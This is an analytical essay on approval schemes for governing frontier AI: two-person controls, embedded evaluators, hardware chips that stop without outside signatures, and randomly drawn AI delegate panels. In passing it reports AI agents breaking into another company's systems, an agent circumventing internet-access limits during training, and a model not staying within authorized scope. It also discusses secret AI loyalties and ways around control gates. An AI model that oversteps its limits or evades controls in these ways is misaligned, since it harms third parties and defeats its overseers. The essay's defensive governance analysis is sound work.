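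A security level describes how well a company guards its weights, but not who must approve a model's release. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework left the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designated. An internal safety group advised on the decision, and the board could reverse it. This resembles the American nuclear system, in which one person can give an order that takes many people to carry out.

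### Gates in software and gates on paper

Anthropic also uses software to control changes to its most sensitive code. It requires extra reviews for some changes, makes engineers sign their changes cryptographically, and assigns particular teams to the critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes. A system like this can reject a change that lacks the right signatures, but reviewers can still approve a change whose effect they misunderstand, as Bybit's approvers did.

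Controls on training runs are weaker. In 2024 a group of international scientists called for a rule that no AI system may improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that it was still unclear what would count as meaningful approval. After a workshop with 20 participants, they recommended that developers be able to detect AI agents that start unauthorized training runs or misuse large amounts of computing power in other ways. Detection may let staff shut down a run before it finishes, but it does not require anyone to approve the run before it starts.

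A company could go further by having its scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, block any job above a certain size until two people approve it. The scheduler would have to count related jobs together so that a requester couldn't avoid the limit by splitting a large run into small ones. Changing the scheduler's rules would also need two approvals.

| Action | What blocks it | A likely way around |
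|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | At Anthropic, software that requires a second approval, and limits on outgoing data | An exception to the controls |
| Changing safeguards | At Anthropic, code review and signed changes for sensitive code | A harmful change that looks routine |
| Starting a large training run | Mostly company policy, as far as developers have disclosed | Splitting the run into smaller jobs |
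| Releasing many agents | Mostly company policy, as far as developers have disclosed | An executive's decision to go ahead |

A company's leaders can change its policy whenever they agree to. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge, and nobody outside the company had to approve the change. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company may have had good reasons, since a pause by one company does little if the others continue.

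### Approvers with the same employer

Two employees can catch each other's mistakes and make it harder for either one to steal model weights. They are much less likely to stop their chief executive, who can dismiss them both. Anthropic's description of two-party approval does not require the second party to come from another team or another employer.

Suppose, as in the opening section, that each approver wrongly approves 5% of bad requests, but 2% of bad requests come from an executive whom every employee obeys. Two employees would then let through about 2.2% of bad requests. Adding a third employee would reduce this only to 2.0%. If the third approver were instead an outsider with the same error rate who did not answer to the executive, the figure would fall to about 0.11%.

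Employees can feel pressure without receiving a direct order. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that the ostensible reason was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. He takes no position on whether the firings were justified, but thinks they could make other employees more reluctant to speak to outsiders. An employee whose job includes refusing her managers' requests might likewise become more reluctant to refuse them.

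### Leaders with a loyal AI workforce

The danger is greatest if the company's own leaders are the threat. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They mean future systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of the work, names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters.

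In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials. Each could refuse, so together they formed an informal threshold scheme. AI systems loyal to one leader could do their work instead. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that at least one will is 88%. If AI systems replace all but two of them, the chance falls to 19%.

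Davidson and colleagues describe two further dangers. One is that somebody could give an AI system a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. If armies, ministries and companies all used copies of that system, the loyalty would be a common cause of failure in institutions that are supposed to check one another. The other is that a few people could have exclusive access to a system with these abilities. A company's leaders could have such access while a new model is running inside the company before its release. A rule that covered only public releases would not constrain them.

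Proposed remedies include testing models for secret loyalties and giving more people access to powerful systems and authority over them. In a threshold scheme, at least one approver should therefore be someone the company's leaders cannot appoint, dismiss or replace with software. The scheme should also cover the company's own use of powerful systems.

The government is the obvious outside approver, but heads of state are also among the likely plotters. A government with only a veto over a company's actions gains less power than one that controls the model, though it could still block companies that displease it and favour one that helps it. Requiring approval from both a government agency and a body the head of state does not control, such as a court or a legislative committee, would reduce that risk but make legitimate requests more likely to stall.

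The argument is a forecast, and nobody has used AI in this way. A company's leaders would have to hide their plans from employees who still understood the systems, and a government might notice and intervene. But two-party approval would come too late if it began only after employees had lost their power to refuse, which is a good reason to set it up while companies still depend on employees.

### Urgent repairs and secrets

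The main argument against an outside veto is that safety work sometimes has to happen fast. Users regularly find jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic aims to strengthen its defences within days to weeks of discovering one. An outside approver who took a week to review each fix could double the time a dangerous jailbreak kept working.

A scheme can avoid most of this delay by requiring an outsider's approval only for loosening safeguards. One company employee could tighten a safeguard or shut down an agent without asking anyone. Some changes both tighten and loosen safeguards, since a patch that closes one hole may open another. The company could make those changes immediately under a temporary permission that expires after perhaps three days unless the outsider confirms it.

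The second argument is that outsiders may leak trade secrets or, worse, help someone steal the weights. Suppose a company gives 200 employees access to a secret and each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Adding ten outsiders with the same risk raises it only to 65%, because the company has already trusted so many people. However, an outsider who works with several companies could leak the secrets of all of them, and a company has less power to discipline an outsider than an employee.

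Having approvers work on the company's premises reduces this risk. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that evaluators inside a company can see more than outside testers while working under stronger security controls. An approver may not need to see the weights. To judge a release, she needs the test results, the known failures and a way to check that the company tested the model it intends to release.

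### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted or delayed its own work several times in 2026. According to its *Path to Astra*, it paused one kind of training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. In September, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training and tool use by its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

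These decisions were probably expensive, and they show that a company can refuse its own requests. But OpenAI alone decided whether to stop and when to resume. After the September pause, it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. If its leaders had preferred to continue, they would not have needed outside approval. The same was true of Anthropic when it suspended some of its higher-risk training for several weeks that summer.

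Relying on each company to stop itself also brings back the unilateralist's curse, because one company can release a dangerous model even if all the others hold back. Competition could make this worse, because a company that pauses may conclude that waiting no longer helps once a rival releases a similar model.

### Evaluators without a veto

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could become second approvers, but they would need independence, enough information to judge a request, and the power to refuse it.

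More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about independence. They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The same day, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm would lead its first such partnership. Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI, so it could have a commercial interest in the success of the models it evaluates. Anthropic said that the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could report incidents, but that Anthropic remained responsible for the models' safety.

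OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models work against their developers' intentions. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests in a six-week pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

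OpenAI controls much of what these assessors can learn. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team speaks to. It can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to meet other employees.

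The terms that thezvi quotes do leave the assessors some independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

None of these evaluators appears to have gained a veto by late November 2026. Their published role is to investigate and report, and their reports may come too late to affect a decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, noted that OpenAI's principles include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it also means the company can keep running a model that should not be running at all while the public waits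 for the report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations may not accomplish much if the findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

The outside auditors of the White House accord are in a similar position. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed this one-page agreement with President Trump on September 29. Each promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. According to the National Law Review, the accord does not define who qualifies as independent, require companies to publish the audits, or penalize a company that breaks its promise. The board committee could be the most powerful of the four layers, because directors can usually overrule or replace executives. It is supposed to ensure that the company fixes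 the problems auditors find, but the accord does not require it to block a release.

Governments can punish a company after an incident. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may make OpenAI and its competitors more careful, but it does not require them to get anyone's approval before the next release.

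If evaluators could veto a release, the company might be less candid with them. It might work better for evaluators to investigate and a different outside body to decide whether to approve. The company's release software could then block any new model that lacked that body's digital signature. A contract or a law could forbid the company to remove this check, but the company would still own the computers that enforced it, and its engineers could rewrite the software.

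## AI chips that stop without outside signatures

An approval check built into AI chips would be much harder for a company's engineers to remove than one in its software. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed such a check in *d/acc*. He would prefer to regulate AI by making people liable for the harm it causes, and offered the hardware check as a stronger measure in case liability was not enough.

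### Three signatures a week

Under his proposal, industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if three major international bodies all provided signatures every week. Consumer computers would not have the chip. At least one of the three bodies would have no ties to a military. The bodies are the approvers in a 3-of-3 scheme, the hardware's owner is the requester, and the trusted chip is the gate.

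The aim was to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years, for example if near-superintelligent AI started doing things that risked a catastrophe. Buterin argued that the scheme would do developers little harm until such a cut was made. He thought the inconvenience of going online every week for a signature would be useful, because it would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to home computers.

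He admitted that this was only a stopgap, since a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. Better training methods would also shorten the pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, better methods would make up for a 90% cut in computing power in about 2.1 years and a 99% cut in about 4.2 years. The pause might last somewhat longer, because researchers would have fewer chips for developing those methods.

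In November 2026 Buterin still argued that slowing the construction of data centres would probably do more good than harm, as Frances (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check*. He expected better algorithms to let today's data centres do in four years what bigger ones could do in two, and he wanted to use the extra time to strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.

### Why the signatures name no device

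The weekly message would in effect only authorize AI hardware to run until a certain date. Every trusted chip would check it against the same three public keys, so a message that worked on one would work on all. Once somebody posted it online, any chip owner could copy it.

The bodies might still give the message privately to a favoured government, whose chips would keep running while the others stopped. Buterin suggested that the hardware could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The favoured government would then have to publish the message before using it, so everyone else could use it too.

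This all-or-nothing design is mainly meant to prevent exemptions for militaries. Buterin thought militaries were the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expected governments to excuse them from ordinary safety laws. If military and civilian data centres use the same hardware, nobody can shut down one without shutting down the other.

The drawback is that the bodies also can't single out a reckless company to stop. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, they would have to choose between stopping every industrial data centre, including those that hospitals rely on, and stopping none. They might almost never refuse to sign, and signing could become as routine as it is for the root key's officers.

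### How often the chips would stop by accident

Suppose each body independently fails to sign in 1% of weeks because of illness, technical faults or confusion. All three then sign in a given week with probability 0.99³, or about 97%. The chance that all three sign for 52 weeks in a row is 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21%, so the chips would have about a 79% chance of stopping at least once in that year.

Under a 2-of-3 rule, the chips stop only if at least two bodies fail to sign in the same week. The chance is about 0.03% a week, or 1.5% a year. But two bodies could then overrule the third, which matters if only one of them recognises a danger. If each had an independent 70% chance of refusing to sign in a real emergency, a 3-of-3 rule would stop the chips 97% of the time and a 2-of-3 rule 78% of the time.

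Longer-lasting signatures may be a better solution. If each body signed every week but each signature lasted two weeks, the chips would stop only when a body missed two weeks in a row. That would also happen in about 1.5% of years, and every body would keep its veto. A deliberate stop could take up to two weeks instead of one, which seems a small drawback unless the emergency is moving very fast.

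A shared failure, such as a month-long cyberattack on all three bodies, would stop the chips under any of these rules.

### When silence means stop

A chip's owner controls what information reaches it, so if the chip ran until it received an order to stop, the owner could block the order. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a permission that expires is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. If the owner cuts the chip off from the network, the chip can't receive a new permission and stops when its current one runs out.

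Because the chips stop unless all three bodies agree to renew, any one body can halt them, and those that want the chips to keep running must persuade the rest. If the chips ran by default and all three had to agree on a stop order, any one body could keep them running, and the burden of persuasion would fall on those that wanted to stop. Stopping by default therefore lets the body most worried about AI decide, rather than the least worried.

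Someone who wants to force the chips to run against the bodies' wishes must obtain new signatures every week, which is much harder than obtaining them once. But anyone can stop the world's AI by putting just one signing office out of action. A missile also stays in its silo if nobody approves a launch, and that does no harm. A week without AI chips could do a great deal of harm, so the signing offices would need protection from sabotage as well as theft.

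### Rules that several states can update

Petrie and colleagues describe a more adaptable device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, which can inspect the data and instructions passing between the chip and the outside world and apply rules to them. For example, it could block a training run above a certain size while letting the same chip run existing models.

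A chip's owner could set the rules alone, without any state taking part, perhaps to prove to a rival that it was keeping a promise. For rules that bind everyone, Aarne and Petrie suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that the approvers should be a small number of major states or groups of states. All of them would have to sign any change to the rules, making it an n-of-n decision. Each version would expire after perhaps three months, but a majority could extend it if the approvers couldn't agree on a new one.

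When its rules expired, a flexHEG could fall back on a basic set that allowed only small computations. This would be less disruptive than a complete stop, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very hard to build into early versions.

### Licences for a set amount of work

Under offline licensing, a chip works only if it has an unused licence from a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licence to a temporary password that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. After that much computation, the chip shuts down or slows until its owner gets another licence. The licence can arrive on a physical device, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), so the chip need not be online.

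Licences of this kind don't stop all chips at once. An owner who ran a chip at half speed could make a month's allowance last two months, whereas Buterin's signatures would expire on the same date for everyone.

The basic version is a 1-of-1 scheme because the regulator holds the signing key. Petrie and colleagues note that a licence could require signatures from several governments. One state could start alone by requiring licences for the chips it exports. Each licence can name a device, so the regulator can stop a single smuggler or reckless company without affecting anyone else.

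The same power lets a regulator favour its friends, and companies would lobby for licences. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a large customer of the chip designer Nvidia. US Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. Even if it had, a department that could switch off a company's chips would come under far more pressure.

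### Inspectors in place of signatures

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. Their proposed agreement would begin without signing keys. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval. Smaller runs would need no approval, and people could keep using existing models.

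Inspectors with physical access to data centres would check what the chips were doing. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go further if those failed. It would also try to develop controls inside the chips, mainly to allow more uses with fewer inspections.

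A newer plan needs no signatures or approvers once the chips leave the factory. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed replacing today's AI chips with ones that can run existing models but can't efficiently train new ones. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that this could support a pause of about ten years if the United States and China both wanted one. Nobody could steal a key or withhold a signature, but ending the pause early would be slow because manufacturers would have to start making the old kind of chip again.

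| Scheme | Who approves | What happens without approval | Role of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's weekly signatures | Three international bodies | All industrial AI hardware stops | Make manufacturers install the trusted chip |
| FlexHEG | The owner, or a group of states | The chip stops or allows only small computations | None for an owner's own promise, essential for worldwide rules |
| Offline licensing | One regulator, or several | One owner's chips stop when their allowance runs out | One exporting state could begin alone |
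| Scher and colleagues' agreement | A coalition led by the United States and China | Larger training runs are illegal | Do nearly all the work |

Buterin's scheme comes closest to working without a sovereign, since no government has to sign anything from week to week. But governments would still have to make factories install the trusted chip, because international bodies can't. He also expected random inspections to check that the chip was there, and governments would have to carry those out too.

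### How close the hardware is

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that a firmware update could add a simple form of offline licensing to existing chips with common security features within a year. A well-equipped attacker might defeat it, though repeating the attack on thousands of chips could be difficult.

FlexHEGs are further away. In November 2024, their developers demonstrated an early prototype and the work received about $4 million in funding. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an overview of the field, says that progress has since stalled and that no flexHEG projects are active, partly because the work is expensive and may bring in little revenue. It mentions two start-ups, Tamper Sec and Earendil, that are developing physical protection for AI hardware.

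The hardest part is protecting the chip from a leading state that has it in its own laboratory. Gekker and colleagues estimated in 2026 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such protection for modules that secure model weights. A tamper-resistant module for AI processors was still several years from production. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had estimated in January 2024 that fully tamper-proof controls would take four to eight years.

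Even the shorter estimate covers only development. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* says that replacing the chips in major data centres might take another three to five years. Adding this to the estimate by Gekker and colleagues gives 4.5 to nine years, so the replacement would finish between roughly 2031 and 2035. A sufficiently frightened government could probably move faster by starting production before the design was finished.

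American law is moving towards tracking AI chips rather than stopping them from running. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. A House of Representatives committee approved it in March 2026, Asianet Newsable reported in *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At the start of December it was still a bill, and lawmakers were trying to attach parts of it to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia had meanwhile begun requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify where their chips were.

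Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one method of verifying a chip's location, which engineers have demonstrated on H100 chips. A server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip answers with a signed proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The bill could help prepare for a licensing scheme, which would also need chips that can prove their identity.

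### Stolen and lost signing keys

A thief with all three signing keys could keep the world's AI hardware running even if all three bodies refused to sign, while a thief with one key could only cancel one body's veto. Each body could split its key among several officers so that no employee could sign alone. Weekly expiry wouldn't stop a thief who still had the keys, because he could sign again the next week.

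The bodies would therefore need a way to make every chip accept new keys. But whoever controlled that procedure could install their own keys and bypass the weekly decision. Without such a procedure, though, a 3-of-3 rule would leave every chip idle permanently if a fire destroyed the only copy of one body's key.

A body might also sign a year's messages in advance, for convenience or under threat, and so give up its veto without anyone noticing. The Drift thief exploited such advance signatures. To prevent this, each message could include a code from that week's newest blockchain entry. Nobody can predict the code, so a valid message would have to be recent.

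### Altered chips

An owner could try to disconnect the gate or interfere with the clock it uses to check whether a signature has expired. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains why a gate needs stronger protection than a device that only reports what a chip has done. A reporting device is secure enough if tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find later. A gate must also permanently disable the chip before an intruder can get past it, much as the most advanced locks inside nuclear weapons disable the weapon.

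*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that protection can be useful without being perfect. It should make tampering cost most attackers more than obeying the rules, and it should ensure that tampering by states leaves evidence. But instead of breaking into finished chips, a state could hide a weakness in the design or add one at the factory, and the whole production run would then have it. Such a common-cause failure could let thousands of chips run without the required signatures.

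Rival states could guard against this by each making a second processor for every device. The device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed, so a hidden weakness in one of them would not be enough to bypass the signature requirement. Aarne and Petrie suggest this and also recommend taking apart and testing a random one in every thousand finished devices. If a state had slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the sample would include at least one 63% of the time. With 10,000 altered chips, detection would be almost certain, but with 100 the chance would be under 10%.

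Random testing is therefore a good defence against large-scale secret training. Fithian told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and probably four to six months. Testing does much less to protect a finished model, because a thief might be able to extract its weights with a single altered device.

### Older chips and other manufacturers

Chips already in use have no such gate, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts they will keep running for a substantial transition period. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a gate, the old chips would still supply 10% of the total after 3.3 years and 1% after 6.6 years. Withholding signatures could not achieve the cuts Buterin wanted until the old chips' share had fallen that far.

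Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so even a small share may be dangerous. If a million old chips were only 1% of the world's stock, they would still be about ten times the number used to train GPT-6 Astra. Offering a software update would not solve this because owners could decline to install it, so Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to find the existing chips. Fithian thinks most would be easy to trace through sales and tax records, but a state that wanted to hide some could presumably falsify its records.

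A few factories make nearly all the most advanced chips, and according to *The Closing Window* (2026), tracking what they produce is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. The factories depend on a single Dutch company for the machines that print the chips. A handful of governments could therefore require a gate on almost every new high-end chip. China has tried to build a complete supply chain of its own, but Fithian says it is not close to succeeding. *The Closing Window* also raises the more speculative possibility that someone will invent a way to make AI chips without enormous factories.

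A state able to make its own chips could leave the scheme by producing some without gates, but this would take time, and other states could respond before it had enough chips. Aarne and Petrie used a simple model of two rival states to test whether leaving would be worthwhile. They assumed that each state valued winning an AI race about 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and that the first to defect would have at most a 75% chance of winning. Even a 10% risk of catastrophe in a race could then keep both in the agreement. This result depends on those assumptions, and leaders who thought the risk was close to zero would have little reason to stay.

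### Refusal as blackmail

Under a 3-of-3 rule, one body could refuse to sign until the others paid it or gave way in an unrelated dispute. Because the signatures are not specific to any device, a state that controlled one of the bodies would also stop its own data centres by withholding a signature. A country that relies on AI would therefore have much more to lose from carrying out the threat than a country with few AI chips.

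The threat is worst if the approver has secretly defeated the gates on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that does this and then withholds its signature, so that its data centres keep working while everyone else's stop. If the agreement relied only on inspections, the other states could respond by breaking the rules themselves, but with gated chips they would first have to defeat their own gates. Major states might refuse to join for that reason.

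Letting a majority extend the current permission reduces the danger of blackmail, because two of the three approvers would have to collude to stop the chips. Letting any single approver extend it would rule out blackmail, but an approver could then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Buterin's requirement to publish signatures on a blockchain would at least expose this.

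Aarne and Petrie also consider the opposite view, that every major power should have a veto because AI could endanger everyone. States behind in AI could use it to demand slower development or a share of the technology. The leading states might call that blackmail, but the gate works the same way whether a state withholds its signature to press such demands or because a model is dangerous.

One compromise would let any two bodies extend the permission for up to four weeks without the third, after which all three would have to sign again. A blackmailer could not cause an immediate shutdown, and the others would have up to four weeks to negotiate or replace the officials responsible. But the chips would also keep running during that time if the third body had refused because it alone had noticed a real danger.

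## Approval by AI delegates of unrelated people

Under Buterin's proposal, everyone would know which three bodies had to sign, so each could be threatened or could demand something in return for its signature. A scheme could avoid this by drawing its approvers at random from a large pool. Keeping thousands of people ready to study a request at short notice would be expensive, and they would work slowly, but AI systems might do the work in minutes. Each of these systems, called a delegate, would act for one person or organisation, its principal.

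Nobody has run such a scheme. Some of its parts exist, but for the whole there are only calculations.

### From a request to an approval

Each request would name one specific action. A laboratory might ask to build a virus with a particular genetic sequence, at a particular site, before a particular date. An AI company asking to release 100,000 agents would have to identify the model they ran on and the tools they could use.

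Once the requester had fixed the wording, a public source would produce a random number. A formula would combine this number with each registered delegate's public key to give the delegate a score, and the 15 delegates with the lowest scores would form the panel. Anyone could repeat the calculation to check the draw. The number must come last because a requester who knew it beforehand could reword his request until the draw suited him, or register new delegates whose keys he knew would score low.

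Each delegate on the panel would then check the request against its principal's standing instructions. One principal might forbid all work on relatives of smallpox, while another might allow it if vaccine researchers outside the laboratory supported it. To approve, a delegate would sign a fingerprint of the request, and the signature would expire after perhaps a day. The gate could be the software in a DNA synthesizer or the scheduler in a data centre. It would carry out the action once it had 12 unexpired signatures from the panel, and would not accept those signatures again.

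*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gate of this kind for actions that AI agents propose. Each permission covers only the final version of an action, expires, and can be used once. The researchers tested a small program that handled simulated money transfers. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission succeeded. The researchers work for a security company and do not claim that the program is ready for real use. They also say their design cannot guarantee that every route to the action passes through the gate.

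The random draw would also give a say to people who could never carry out the action themselves and who would be left out of a vote among capable parties. An attacker might have only the few minutes between the draw and the vote to threaten a panel member. Principals would have to be unable to change their AI delegates' instructions during that time, because otherwise a kidnapper could force them to.

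### A 12-of-15 draw

Suppose that an attacker controls some share of a large register. He gets a dangerous request approved if at least 12 of the 15 delegates drawn are his. He can also block proper requests by having his delegates refuse them, and for that he needs only four of the 15. The binomial formula gives the chance of each:

| Attacker's share of the register | Chance of forcing one request through | Proper requests he can block |
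|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 3 billion | 6% |
| 20% | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| One third | 1 in 3,500 | 79% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 98% |

An attacker can raise these chances by making repeated requests. With 20% of the delegates, an attacker could make 1,000 requests and still have only a 0.1% chance of success. With 50%, the attacker would have an even chance after about 39 requests. A fee for each request, or a deposit that the requester loses if the panel refuses, would make repeated requests more expensive.

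The figures assume that the other delegates judge correctly. If each of them wrongly approves 5% of bad requests, independently, the attacker with 20% succeeds about eight times in a million instead of once.

Blocking is the more serious weakness at that level, because about a third of proper requests would fail. Allowing one new draw after a refusal would cut that share to 12% but nearly double the attacker's chance of forcing a bad request through. A larger panel with a slightly lower threshold works better. Under a 40-of-60 rule, an attacker controlling 20% of the delegates could block about 0.5% of proper requests, and one controlling 50% could force through 0.7% of bad ones. Sixty human experts would be far too expensive for most requests, but 60 AI delegates might be affordable.

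### One party posing as many

Software is easy to copy, so an attacker could register one delegate under thousands of names. If the register contains 40,000 delegates of real, unrelated people, adding 10,000 false ones gives the attacker a 20% share, and adding 40,000 gives him half. The extra 30,000 registrations raise his chance of success from one in a million to 1.8% and might cost him almost nothing.

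In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considered a network whose members know one another only through messages, and showed that without a trusted authority to certify identities, such an attack is always possible except under unrealistic conditions. Two newcomers can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once.

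Some parties can solve many more puzzles than others because they have much more computing power. Someone with 1,000 times as much as the weakest computer the network admits can pass as 1,000 members. The network must also test everybody at the same moment. Otherwise an attacker can use one computer to solve puzzles one after another and collect an unlimited number of names.

Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for him, ten corrupt members can admit as many invented people as they like. Even an attacker with one weak computer can get 100 names accepted if 1,000 honest members test newcomers at different times, because he can show a different name to each group of ten.

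To limit such attacks, all the members would therefore need nearly equal resources and would have to test every newcomer simultaneously. A newcomer would also need more vouchers than there were corrupt members. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in any large network. They look even less realistic for a register that includes both home computer users and companies with 100,000 AI chips.

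Some networks that appear to work without an authority rely on an unnoticed one. Douceur's example is a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses and so depended on ICANN. A register of delegates that required a phone number or passport would similarly depend on the companies or governments that issue them.

### Counting people instead of programs

The register could instead admit one delegate per person. "Proof of personhood" systems check for this. The best known, World ID, scans people's irises and comes from a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. In April 2026 the company said it had 18 million iris-verified users, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*.

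The company has begun to connect AI agents to these identities. The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents* describes a tool that lets people register agents under their World ID, so that websites can tell that a real person authorized each one. According to U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents*, a report in the cryptocurrency trade press, one person can register several agents, but websites can see that they act for the same person. A register could use the same information to give that person one place in the draw instead of several.

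Iris scanning has its own error rate. *BioBind* (2026), a proposal for combining biometric checks with cryptography, explains that cryptography alone cannot stop somebody from obtaining two credentials, because the system must also recognise people who return. If it fails to recognise a returning person once in 10,000 tries, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has up to a 10% chance of getting a second credential.

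Buying other people's credentials is probably easier. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that World ID's guarantee holds only if nobody can resell or share a credential or have an automated agent generate one. If people would sell theirs for $100 each, half of a register of 50,000 would cost $2.5 million, which many companies could afford. Half of a register of 18 million would cost $900 million, and it would be hard to buy from nine million people in secret. Such a scheme would therefore be much safer with a very large register.

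Governments could certify people instead. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that states issue the credentials and that websites receive only anonymous tokens, in limited numbers. It notes that one issuer trusted by every user in the world would be hard to establish. Using many states as issuers avoids this problem, but a state could invent citizens or tell real ones how to instruct their delegates. The draw could limit each country to two of the 15 seats, so that twelve approvals would have to come from at least six countries.

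A few cryptocurrencies use methods that don't need scanners or states. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) describes two that hold physical gatherings, where each attendee receives one token. If all the gatherings took place at the same time, nobody could attend two. This would come close to meeting Douceur's conditions, since everyone would take the test at once and has exactly one body. Duniter itself asks existing members to certify new ones, so a group of members could certify people who don't exist.

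All of these methods count people, and none shows that their delegates are different, so fifteen verified strangers could all have chosen the same model. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that proof of personhood depends on a human body or human relationships, while an AI system is easy to duplicate. No current standard lets a voting system count AI voters as distinct.

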